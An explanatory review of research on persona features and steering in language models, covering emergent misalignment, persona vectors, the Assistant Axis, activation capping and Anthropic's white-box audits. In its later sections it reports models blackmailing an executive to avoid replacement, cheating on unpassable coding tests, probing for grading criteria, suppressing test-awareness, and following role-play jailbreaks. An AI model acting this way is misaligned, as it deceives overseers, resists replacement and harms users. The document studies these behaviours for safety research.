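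Measuring this effect exactly would have required a separate run of the model for each of about 2 million latents, so the researchers used the gradient to estimate the effects all at once. This estimate assumes that the loss changes at a steady rate between the current activation and the average, so it can be wrong when the effect levels off. The researchers averaged δ over the prompt's tokens, subtracted the good answer's value from the bad answer's, and averaged the differences over many pairs of answers.

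They tried this with 35 pairs of answers on a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information, and with 148 pairs on a model that sometimes inappropriately endorsed a simulated user's beliefs. In each case, they steered with the top 100 latents by attribution and the top 100 by change in activity. More of the latents chosen by attribution changed the behaviour, and their average effect was larger.

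The same latent ranked first in both cases. It was also the most effective at steering a well-behaved model towards the two behaviours, increasing misalignment by 53% and inappropriate endorsement by 40%. On web text, it was most active on heated political argument, and steering with it produced aggressive, sometimes violent rhetoric. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" latent, which describes a way of speaking rather than a character.

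### Repeating the work on open models

*Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (Arditi and Chen, 2025) reports similar work, which the pair had begun in an Anthropic fellowship before they learned of OpenAI's study. They fine-tuned two small chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on bad medical advice. Their SAEs, which had about 131,000 features, were trained on the chat models instead of the base models.

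The researchers subtracted the original model's average activation from the fine-tuned model's, using only the last token before the reply. They then looked for the SAE features closest in direction to this difference. In Llama, one of these features was most active on jailbreaks that ask for an evil character, and another on "AntiGPT" jailbreaks, which ask the model to do the opposite of what it normally would. Removing ten hand-picked features from one layer of each model significantly reduced misalignment but didn't eliminate it. The ten Llama features also became more active after training on good medical advice, which surprised the researchers, though the increase was smaller than after bad advice.

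Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, handled that problem by comparing two fine-tuned models, one trained on good advice and one on bad advice in the same subject. Changes that any training on that subject would cause should then largely cancel out. They tested four open models with medical, legal and security advice, and the models trained on bad advice gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time.

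The researchers took the features that had risen most and chose those whose labels suggested a link to misalignment, such as jailbreaks, manipulation or sarcasm. They then used each feature to steer models trained on good advice. As in OpenAI's study, they allowed at most 10% incoherent answers.

| Model | Features tested | Features that caused misalignment | Highest misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
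| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% |

The strongest feature in Gemma 3 closely resembles OpenAI's toxic persona latent. It was most active on attempts to make the assistant uncensored or evil. Steering with it made the model call itself a harmful assistant and propose cruel plans, and caused more misalignment than any of the fine-tuning runs.

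To check whether the labels had helped, Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 random features from those that had shifted most in each model. In the three models for which they report averages, the random features produced misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time, compared with 2.2–4.6% for the chosen ones. The size of a feature's increase didn't predict how well it steered. This supports Dupre la Tour and Mossing's argument against choosing features by change in activity alone.

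The study also supports OpenAI's finding about the assistant. Features for refusal, safety advice and the assistant's identity became less active after training on bad advice. Restoring a feature related to the assistant's role reduced misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7% in the Llama model trained on bad medical advice.

Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features. Many were about fictional villains or people who control and abuse others. After fine-tuning on tidied versions of these documents, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers at most 4.6% of the time, and at that setting nearly a third of its answers were incoherent. Training on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same documents raised the misalignment rate to 10.4%, with fewer than 10% of answers incoherent. When the questions and answers were based on random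 documents, the rate was 4.0%. The subject matter therefore contributes, but so does either the question-and-answer format or GPT-4o-mini's writing style. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant's role instead of creating a new one.

These studies confirm that small open models contain features that can cause and reduce emergent misalignment, but they don't show that finding those features requires an SAE. Wang and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Soligo and colleagues subtracted a misaligned model's average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. Adding the difference to a normal model's activations made it misaligned, and removing that direction from several misaligned models made them better aligned. In this case, the SAE's main advantage was giving researchers texts that suggested what the direction might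 represent.

### A character or a style?

Wang and colleagues define a persona broadly, as a consistent quality in a model's behaviour, its handling of knowledge or its style. By that definition, a reliably sarcastic tone is a persona, even if it is also a style. They make the stronger claim that #10 represents a simulated character with consistent traits. OpenAI goes further and suggests predicting how training will generalise by asking "What sort of person would excel at the task".

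The stronger claim has the most support for #10, because of its response to character jailbreaks. But prompts that describe a rule-breaking character may also share a theatrical style that other jailbreaks lack. The evidence for the sarcastic, provocative and assistant latents fits a tone or writing style about as well as a character. Vetter and colleagues likewise found that some features were active on texts that shared a mocking or cynical tone but no common subject. They suggest that such features may come from styles spread across the web.

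Nadaf tested the distinction in Qwen2.5 14B, an open chat model. The model processed the same answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing them as carefully cautious. Because the answer was identical, the difference in the model's activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Nadaf did this for four subjects and found the few directions along which the activations differed most in each. These sets of directions overlapped by 0.51 on average, where 1 means identical, compared with less than 0.001 for random ones.

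Nadaf then repeated the procedure with contrasts in style, such as formal and casual speech. About 82% of what the persona directions had in common lay outside the style directions, so personas and styles overlap in this model but are not the same. However, the test compared only reckless and cautious speakers, so it shows that one disposition differs from style but doesn't show that the directions represent a whole character.

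The persona directions also affected behaviour. When Nadaf removed them from the activations throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. But removing the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the method may have prevented misalignment by blocking that learning altogether. Anthropic's preventative steering does the opposite, adding an unwanted direction during training.

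These results come from one author and one model. Nadaf's fine-tuning runs also differed from Betley and colleagues' study in that insecure code presented as teaching material produced at least as much misalignment as ordinary insecure code (4.5–8.0% against 1.8–5.2%).

If fine-tuning gives a model one malicious character, that character should show up in different kinds of test. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) checked this in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data. They showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled. Models trained on bad medical, financial or extreme sports advice chose the misaligned one at least 96% of the time. Models trained on insecure code, or on bad legal or security advice, always chose the aligned one. But when these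 three models answered each question ten times, they gave at least one harmful answer to between 65% and 97% of the questions.

The second group also tended to disown harmful answers. When Weckauff and colleagues showed the insecure-code model one of its own harmful answers beside an alternative, it picked its own only 14% of the time. This means that a model's description of itself is a poor guide to its behaviour, and that different bad datasets don't all produce the same character. It doesn't rule out a persona, because a deceitful character might also deny being harmful.

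Costa and Vicente (2026) propose in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to play characters. They had four models, including GPT-4o, answer a questionnaire about moral views as 100 different people. GPT-4o chose the highest or lowest rating 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. A measure of how consistently the models answered the same question as the same person fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code and by 60% after secure code. Much of the instability therefore comes from fine-tuning itself, even on harmless examples.

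## Anthropic's persona vectors and the Assistant Axis

OpenAI found its persona latents by training a model on bad data and searching for what had changed. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (August 2025) describes a more direct method, which starts from the name of a trait. The paper reports experiments on two small open chat models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and focuses on three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. In January 2026, a second project looked for a direction corresponding to the Assistant persona as a whole. Both projects came out of fellowships and used open models instead of Claude.

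### From a description to a vector

A user gives an automated pipeline a trait and a plain description of it. The pipeline writes prompts that bring out the trait and others that bring out its opposite, and the model answers under both. The persona vector is the average activation over answers under the trait prompts minus the average over answers under the opposite prompts.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) includes the template for a similar pipeline. A language model uses a description of the trait to write five pairs of instructions, 40 questions and a marking guide. For impoliteness, one instruction is to be harsh and its partner is to remain polite and respectful. The questions must give the model a chance to show the trait without asking for it. Another model uses the guide to score each answer from 0 to 100.

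Anthropic checked its vectors by steering models with them. Adding the evil vector made the models talk about unethical acts. The sycophancy vector made them flatter the user, and the hallucination vector made them invent facts. Anthropic also tried vectors for politeness, apathy, humour and optimism.

Persona vectors use the same subtraction and steering as CAA, and Panickssery and colleagues had already made vectors for sycophancy and hallucination. *VSPO* (2026), a paper on steering during reinforcement learning, treats persona vectors as a specialised form of Activation Addition and CAA. The extraction is new in that it needs only a description of the trait and compares free-form answers the model wrote itself, whereas CAA uses a set of multiple-choice questions.

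This makes new vectors easy to produce, but the contrast is less controlled than in CAA, where the paired texts differ by a single token. A cruel answer and a kind one may also differ in tone, length and subject, and averaging may not cancel these differences.

The pipeline also works better for some traits than others. *PERSONA* (2026) applied the same kind of vector to other personality traits and found that expression rose steadily with the coefficient, though traits the model already showed, such as dependability, had little room to rise. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found traits that the standard procedure couldn't extract at all. A vector from a related, fine-tuned version of the model could recover the missing direction, so the failure didn't mean the direction was absent. The paper treats persona vectors as a map of what training has encouraged or resisted, and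 rejects the idea that they work like sliders.

Some of that map appears to form during pre-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took vectors from successive stages in the pre-training of Apertus-8B, an open model, and used them to steer the finished chat version. Even early vectors for impoliteness and sycophancy mostly worked, but vectors for evil had almost no effect if they came from before the 13-trillion-token mark.

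### Predicting a trait before the answer

Anthropic wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, and measured the projection of the model's activations onto the persona vector just before the model began its answer. Answers with higher projections tended to show more of the trait, so a program could warn that an answer is likely to be sycophantic before the model starts writing it. Anthropic suggests tracking the projection over a long conversation or a training run, and perhaps showing it to users.

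However, the test was fairly easy because the system prompts differed in how strongly they asked for the trait, so the projection may have reflected the instruction as much as any disposition of the model. It would be harder to predict which of several identically worded requests would get a flattering answer.

### Adding "evil" to keep it out of the weights

The more unusual use of persona vectors is during fine-tuning. Inspired by the discovery of emergent misalignment, Anthropic built several datasets that give a model bad traits. One contained only maths problems with wrong answers, yet models trained on it became more evil and sycophantic and hallucinated more.

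Anthropic first tried to repair such models after training by subtracting the persona vector while the models generated answers. This reduced the unwanted traits but also made the models less capable. The researchers then tried adding the vector while the model trained on the bad data and removing it afterwards. Anthropic calls this preventative steering and compares it to a vaccine.

An invented example shows why it can work. Suppose the projection onto the evil vector is normally 1, and the bad examples are easiest to predict when it is 5. Ordinary fine-tuning reduces the model's errors by changing the weights until they supply the missing 4. If the researchers add 4 during training, fitting the examples no longer requires changing the weights in that direction. When they stop adding the vector, the projection returns to 1. If they add only 3, the weights still learn to supply the remaining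 1.

Real training changes many directions at once, so the cancellation is never this exact. The explanation also holds only if the evil direction helps the model predict bad examples. OpenAI had reported a similar result in GPT-4o, where adding the toxic persona direction lowered the loss on every set of wrong advice.

By the same arithmetic, training on harmless data should leave the model with less of the trait than before. Such data requires no change in the trait, so the weights should learn −4 to offset the added 4. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, tested this by training Qwen2.5 7B on sound medical answers. Sycophancy and hallucination, which the model normally showed to some degree, fell to about zero. Evil was already near zero and stayed there.

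### What preventative steering costs

In Anthropic's experiments, preventative steering caused little or no loss on MMLU, while subtracting the vector after training could lower the score. One reason is that preventative steering stops when training ends, whereas subtraction affects every answer the model gives, including those in which the trait would never have appeared.

MMLU doesn't measure whether the model still learned what the training was meant to teach, so Chen and Arditi tested this with 1,000 facts about events after Qwen's training data ended. They wrote 20 questions and answers about each fact, fine-tuned the model on them, and asked about the facts with different wording. They expected the training to increase hallucination, because a new fact and an invented one are both statements the model wouldn't otherwise have made.

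| Qwen2.5 7B | New facts answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Before training | about 6% |
| After ordinary training | 93% |
| After training, with the hallucination vector subtracted | 37% |
| After training with preventative steering | 79% |

Both steered rows use the steering strength that brought hallucination back to its original level. Subtraction reduced the model's new knowledge by 56 percentage points, and preventative steering reduced it by 14. Preventative steering also left the MMLU score intact, which suggests that a developer who checked only general knowledge would have missed the 14-point loss.

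MMLU also doesn't measure refusals. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) repeated the method on the two models Anthropic had used and on Qwen2.5 14B. They used steering coefficients from 0 to 3 and tested the fine-tuned models on three sets of harmful requests. In the table, attack success is the share of requests in one set, HarmBench, that drew a harmful answer. Without preventative steering, the fine-tuned models had trait scores between 89% and 100%.

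| Model | Trait | Trait score at coefficient 3 | Attack success at 0 | Attack success at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

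MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points as the coefficient changed, which agrees with Anthropic's result. But the traits remained strong in most of the models. Tang and colleagues suppressed hallucination much less than Chen and Arditi did, which may be because Tang and colleagues steered a single layer and Chen and Arditi steered all of them.

The hallucination vector had a larger effect on refusals than on hallucination. Training on made-up answers seems to have weakened the models' refusals, and preventative steering avoided much of that damage. In the sycophancy results for the 14B model, the HarmBench figure didn't change, but compliance with the unsafe requests in XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from one training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The audit still gives developers a reason to test refusals separately, because MMLU scores stayed flat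 both when refusals improved and when they got worse.

There are alternatives to preventative steering. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) found that persona vectors reduced emergent misalignment by about 95% and took less than an hour each to compute on one graphics processor. It nevertheless recommends mixing carefully chosen safety examples into the training data, which preserved the model's ability to learn its task. The researchers suspected that adding these examples does less harm than imposing an evil vector, but left a full test to later work.

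*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) gets a similar effect with a prompt. The researchers added the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples and left it out after training. This substantially reduced emergent misalignment in all three settings they tested, presumably because the prompt accounted for the bad behaviour, so training didn't have to build it into the weights.

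The behaviour can still return under other prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained with one such prompt gave misaligned answers 2% of the time without a system prompt, compared with 11% for models trained without it. The first group's rate rose to 13% under some other prompts. These experiments involved no steering, but they are a reason to test a preventatively steered model under many prompts before concluding that the trait is gone.

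### Flagging training data by projection

A developer can also use a persona vector before training starts, to find problematic training examples. Anthropic gave each example a score called the projection difference, which estimates how much training on it would increase a trait. These scores predicted well which of Anthropic's own datasets would produce which traits.

The researchers then scored LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with language models. They fine-tuned models separately on the highest-scoring, lowest-scoring, and random examples. Models trained on high-scoring examples showed more of the trait than those trained on random ones, and models trained on low-scoring examples typically showed less. The pattern held even after another language model removed the examples that openly showed the trait.

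The vector flagged some conversations that an ordinary content filter had missed and that would have looked harmless to a reader. Requests for romantic or sexual roleplay had high sycophancy scores. Conversations in which a model answered a vague question without enough information encouraged hallucination.

*Concept Influence* (2026) tested projection against other ways of ranking training examples, using Qwen2.5 7B and the evil trait. Removing the highest-ranked examples reduced misalignment, and training on only the top 10–20% could make the model more evil than training on the full dataset. Projection beat influence functions, an established way to estimate each example's effect on the trained model, when the bad data resembled the test questions, but it was much less reliable when the data differed more from them. For GSM8K, the maths dataset, it sometimes failed to find the harmful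 examples at all. Anthropic had been surprised that training on mistaken maths affected a model's character, so projection can fail in the cases a developer is least likely to anticipate.

### Mapping 275 characters

Each persona vector represents one trait. Lu and colleagues instead asked where the Assistant persona sits among all the characters a model can play. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, three open chat models larger than the two Anthropic had used earlier.

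With help from Claude, the researchers listed 275 roles, including editor, jester, ghost and hive. They wrote five system prompts for each role and 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. Each model answered every question under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. Each model also answered the questions as itself.

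A judge model sorted the answers by whether they fully played the role, partly played it while still identifying as an AI, or didn't play it. The researchers averaged the middle-layer activations over all answer tokens, separately for full and partial performances. A role could therefore have two vectors, and each model had between 377 and 463 role vectors in total.

They then used principal component analysis to rank the directions along which the role vectors differ most. Accounting for 70% of the variation between roles took only 4 components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama, although the list had hundreds of characters. On ordinary chat answers, however, the components explained only 19–34% of the variation in activations. Most of the rest probably reflects the answers' subject matter and sentence structure.

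The first component was nearly the same in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and ghosts, bards and bohemians were at the other. On a scale from 0 for the lowest role to 1 for the highest, the default Assistant was 0.03 from one end of this component and between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end of the other leading components. In these models, the largest difference between characters is therefore roughly how much they resemble the Assistant.

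For their experiments, Lu and colleagues calculated a more direct version of this direction, which they call the Assistant Axis:

Assistant Axis = (average activation as the default Assistant) − (average of the fully played roles)

The Assistant Axis calculated by subtraction had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component at the middle layer of each model. Lu and colleagues recommend the subtraction for replications because the first component in another model might represent something else. Like a CAA vector, the axis is a difference between two averages, but one of them is taken over many characters. The result depends on which characters are included, and the researchers acknowledge that their list is probably incomplete.

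### An axis older than the assistant

To test whether post-training created this axis or the base model already had it, the researchers fed the role-playing answers of Gemma's chat model through the base model and repeated the analysis. The first components of the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.93. Because both versions processed the same text, this shows that the base model represents the characters similarly when it reads their answers, but not that it would play them the same way.

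In a steering test, Lu and colleagues added the Assistant Axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B to the base models while they completed sentences such as "My job is to". The completions shifted towards supportive and professional roles, such as therapist and consultant, and spiritual or religious purposes appeared less often. When the sentence began "I would describe myself as", traits such as friendliness and kindness became more common.

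The researchers conclude that the Assistant inherits mainly from helpful human characters and that post-training adds associations such as being an AI. The abstract of *The Assistant Axis* for the machine-learning conference ICML no longer mentions base models or calls the axis the leading component, but that doesn't necessarily mean the researchers have withdrawn those claims.

### Moving a model along the axis

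To test whether the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues assigned the chat models 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger. The models normally took on these roles while still identifying as an AI. When Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it said a laboratory at Alibaba had developed it. When the researchers subtracted the axis from its activations, it said it had been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose.

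If steering a model away from the Assistant makes it more willing to take on roles, steering it towards the Assistant should help it resist jailbreaks that rely on role-play. The researchers sampled 1,100 jailbreak attempts covering 44 categories of harm. Each paired a harmful question with a system prompt describing a character who would comply. The attempts succeeded 65.3–88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5–4.5% when the model received the question alone.

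Steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced harmful answers. The model usually gave a harmless answer to the same question rather than refusing. When Llama was told to play an eco-extremist and asked for tactics to disrupt businesses, the steered model suggested boycotts and reports to regulators instead of sabotage.

### Persona drift

A model can also move along the axis without a jailbreak, which Lu and colleagues call persona drift. To study it, they had other language models act as users in conversations about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each domain. They repeated the experiment with three different models as the user, Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, so that the result wouldn't depend on one model's habits.

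The models stayed within the Assistant's normal range during coding and writing conversations, but moved far towards the role-playing end during therapy-like and philosophical ones. This happened in all three models and with all three simulated users. Emotional disclosures, requests for a particular author's voice, and demands that the model describe its own experience led to the lowest projections. Requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations kept the model near the Assistant end.

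A model seems to end up far from the Assistant mainly because the user keeps sending messages that put it there, rather than through a gradual build-up. The content of the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from the previous answer. In one conversation, a jailbreak made Qwen play a broker of insider information, but its projection returned to the Assistant's range after a series of ordinary how-to questions. It then refused half the time when the user asked about obtaining a fake passport.

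A model's distance from the Assistant persona moderately predicts whether it will give harmful answers. The researchers started conversations with each of the 275 roles, asked a harmful question in the second turn, and compared the model's position on the axis in its first response with the harmfulness of its second. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounted for roughly 15–27% of the variation in harmfulness. Models near the Assistant end rarely gave harmful answers. Further away, harmfulness depended heavily on the character. The demon gave more harmful answers than the angel, for example, though both are about equally far from the Assistant.

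In longer case studies, drift coincided with some alarming replies. When a simulated user who believed they were awakening an AI mentioned that their family was worried, Qwen replied, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". Llama presented itself as a special companion to a simulated user in distress and later endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind.

### Activation capping

Adding the Assistant Axis at every token might prevent such replies, but it also risks reducing the model's abilities. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which changes an activation only when it has moved too far from the Assistant:

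h′ = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the threshold. Despite its name, the method sets a floor of τ on the projection h · v. It raises any lower projection to exactly τ and otherwise leaves h unchanged, because the minimum is then zero.

In this example, the invented vector v = (0.6, 0, 0.8) from earlier stands for the Assistant Axis, and τ is 1.5. The activation h = (1, 2, −2) has a projection of −1, which is 2.5 below τ. The formula adds 2.5 × (0.6, 0, 0.8), giving (2.5, 2, 0), whose projection is 1.5. An activation of (2.8, 2, 0.4) has a projection of 2, so it stays as it is. Ordinary steering would have moved both activations by the same amount, and clamping would have set both projections to the same value.

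The researchers set the threshold at the 25th percentile of the projections from their role-playing experiments. That is about the Assistant's average projection, so capping also adjusts some ordinary answers. Capping one layer wasn't enough, and the best settings covered 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the middle or later part of each model.

Capping reduced harmful answers to the 1,100 jailbreaks by roughly 50% according to Anthropic's summary, and by nearly 60% according to the paper. The jailbreaks succeeded 65–89% of the time without capping, so between roughly a quarter and just under half of them would still have worked. Performance held up on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence, and some settings improved it slightly.

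Lu and colleagues chose the best layers and threshold for capping using these same tests, so the figures probably overstate its performance slightly. They then replayed the case studies with capping on. Qwen responded more cautiously to the user's claims about AI consciousness, and Llama identified the suicidal messages as signs of serious distress. The simulated users' messages stayed the same, though a real user might have reacted to the more cautious answers by pressing harder or leaving.

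### One axis and many kinds of conversation

The measurements behind the cap came from English text. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) repeated the extraction in 31 languages on Qwen3 32B, using a random selection of 30 roles and 50 questions. Their English axis closely replicated the published one, with a cosine similarity of 0.964. For the other languages, similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Two separate Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886, so sampling noise explains only a small part of the gap between Swahili and English.

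Differences between languages matter more for capping than for steering. When Yoo and colleagues steered away from the Assistant during a persona jailbreak, using a language's own axis instead of the English one raised the rate of harmful answers by only 2.1 percentage points. But in all 30 other languages, the model's normal state fell below the English threshold. A cap set for English would therefore keep adjusting the model even when it was behaving normally in Swahili or Spanish. The researchers didn't test how these adjustments would change its answers, and no human checked the translated prompts.

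Placing characters on a single line from Assistant to non-Assistant also leaves out what they have in common. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used SAEs to compare Gemma 3 4B in three situations: answering as itself, playing a role such as a janitor or a dog, and writing a story about characters. The roles kept a core of features associated with the Assistant and added others for style and subject, while the story characters lacked this core. On this account, a model playing a janitor is still partly the Assistant, which fits Lu and colleagues' observation that models often play a role while identifying as an AI.

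Danilov and colleagues also found features that separate detached answers from immersed ones, in both roles and stories. When the user expressed strong emotion, these features sometimes became active even though the model was supposed to be answering as itself, and its answers turned theatrical. Gemma entered this state immediately, while Llama 3.1 8B took several turns. The researchers regard this shift as a feature-level counterpart to drift along the Assistant Axis.

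*ContextEcho* (2026) qualifies Lu and colleagues' finding that coding keeps a model in character. It tested 23 frontier models from 10 organisations in long sessions where the model works as a coding agent. Some drifted substantially, mainly in tone and in how they described themselves. Lu and colleagues' conversations stopped after 15 turns, and they measured activations instead of behaviour, so the two findings can both be right. Condensing the earlier part of a session didn't reliably restore the model's original manner, but inserting a single exchange of about 78 tokens largely did, so developers may be able to correct this kind of drift without access to activations.

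Lu and colleagues acknowledge several remaining limits. They used language models to simulate most of the users. Parts of the Assistant persona may not correspond to any linear direction in the activations, or may be encoded in the weights without appearing in the activations at all. The three models they tested were not frontier models, and none reasoned before answering. They consider using activation capping in a real product an open problem.

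## Steering in the labs' tests of their own models

Anthropic developed persona vectors and the Assistant Axis on other companies' open models. It describes its work on its own models mostly in system cards, the reports on testing that developers publish with new models. A developer could steer a model or read its activations for research or in an audit before release. After release, it could do the same to monitor the model or control what it writes. Anthropic's documents describe research and audits in detail but give much less evidence that it steers its models or reads their activations after release. The documents also don't establish whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind audits its models in the same way.

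### Auditing Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, published in September 2025, describes an initial attempt to audit a frontier model through its internal representations. Researchers call such tests white-box because they examine the model's internals as well as its answers.

The audit began with model diffing. The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a version of the model saved during post-training, checked that the SAE worked about equally well on other versions, and used it to compare an early version with the final one. Feature activity barely changed on text like the pre-training data. It changed a lot on random chat questions, but most of the features that changed represented conversation formatting, so a large change in activity doesn't necessarily mean a change in the model's character.

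Other changes looked like the reverse of what OpenAI had seen after fine-tuning models on bad advice. In tests that tempt the model to misbehave, two features became less active during post-training. One represents mystical-sounding and often harmful AI characters, and the other represents jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic regards this as evidence, though only correlational, that post-training had inhibited alternative personas.

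The researchers also exaggerated the differences between Sonnet 4.5 and earlier models. This method changes a model's outputs instead of its activations. Before a model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, it gives each one a score, and the researchers calculated

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

With α = 1, a token that scored 2 in the old model and 3 in the new one gets 4. A habit that training slightly strengthened therefore becomes easier to see. The amplified Sonnet 4.5 was blunter and sometimes began its reply to a mistaken user with "Let me offer a reality check here". Anthropic suggests that taking efforts to reduce sycophancy too far could make a model rude.

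Researchers used steering in the audit to find out whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaves better because it recognises that it is being tested. When they suppressed representations related to that recognition, the model misbehaved more often in some tests and no more often in others. Even in the worst case, it did no worse than the earlier models Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Mostly it became more willing to go along with harmful instructions, and it didn't pursue harmful goals of its own. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, a news report on the card, also stresses that the results don't suggest a secretly misaligned model.

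Steering with random features at the same strength had weaker effects, so general disturbance is unlikely to explain the result, although the steering may have damaged the model's reasoning somewhat. Without steering, the activity of the relevant features predicted misbehaviour only weakly. These representations can affect the model's behaviour, but they account for little of its ordinary variation.

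Anthropic concludes that a model may look safer in tests than it will be in use. It recommends making white-box audits a standard part of pre-release safety testing for frontier models.

### Emotion vectors

After Sonnet 4.5's release, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, investigated whether the model's representations of emotions affect its behaviour. They listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, they had Claude write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, telling it to convey the emotion without naming it. They then recorded the model's activations starting at the 50th token of each story, by which point the emotion should be clear.

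The vector for an emotion e is

v(e) = m(e) − m̄

where m(e) is the average activation over the stories about that emotion and m̄ is the average across all the emotions. Each emotion is therefore contrasted with the others, and nobody has to write an opposite for it. The researchers also removed from each vector the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral dialogues, since these probably reflect something other than emotion.

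In one check, a user told the model how much Tylenol they had taken for back pain. As the researchers raised the dose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector became less active. Only the number in the prompt had changed, so the vectors were responding to its meaning in context.

The researchers then asked the model to choose between pairs of 64 activities, and converted its choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Steering with "blissful" while the model read an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a gain of 212 points raises an activity's chance of being chosen over an equally rated one from 50% to about 77%. Across 35 emotions, the steering effects closely followed the correlations in the unsteered model (r = 0.85), though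 such correlations are often a poor guide to the effects of steering.

Sofroniew and colleagues tested an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 for blackmail, because the released model too often recognises the scenario as a test. The model plays an email assistant that discovers it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge of replacing it is having an affair. The researchers steered the model with vectors 5% as long as a typical activation.

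| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards desperate | 72% |
| Away from desperate | 0% |
| Towards calm | 0% |
| Away from calm | 66% |

For both vectors, steering in opposite directions had opposite effects. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't seem to depend simply on whether an emotion is pleasant.

The blackmail rate can also fall without the model behaving any better. Steering towards "angry" raised the rate at lower strengths, but at higher strengths the rate fell because the model told the whole company about the affair and so had nothing left to threaten with. A developer who looked only at the blackmail rate would have counted this as an improvement.

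Sofroniew and colleagues next used seven coding tasks whose tests no honest solution can pass. The model cheated about 5% of the time when they steered it away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when they steered it towards "desperate". Cheating fell from about 65% when they suppressed "calm" to about 10% when they strengthened it. In one example, the desperation vector led the model to cheat while its reasoning still read as composed, so someone reading the transcript could have caught the cheating but not the representation that contributed to it.

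However, steering towards "calm", like steering towards "happy" or "loving", made the model more sycophantic, and steering away from them made it harsher. When a user claimed that their paintings predicted disasters, the unsteered model politely suggested coincidence. With the "loving" vector added, the model told them not to fear their gift.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and say their results don't show whether the model feels anything. The vectors also activate for the emotions of users and fictional characters, so an active "desperate" vector isn't always about Claude.

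### Watching Claude Mythos Preview during training

By April 2026, Anthropic was also reading features while it trained a model. Its *System Card* (2026) describes how it did this for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners for cyber defence. The researchers first used contrast pairs to find SAE features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress. At intervals during post-training, they sampled transcripts and flagged those in which a feature's peak activity reached the top 1% of a reference set. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded groups in which the model was merely reading or writing fiction about the concept. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

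In one flagged transcript, a feature for strategic manipulation was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria used to grade its work. In another, the model had to delete files, but a bug in the training task left it without the tool to do so. It emptied the files instead, and a feature for guilt and shame was active while it planned this. The solution was valid, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it might teach the model to ignore restrictions.

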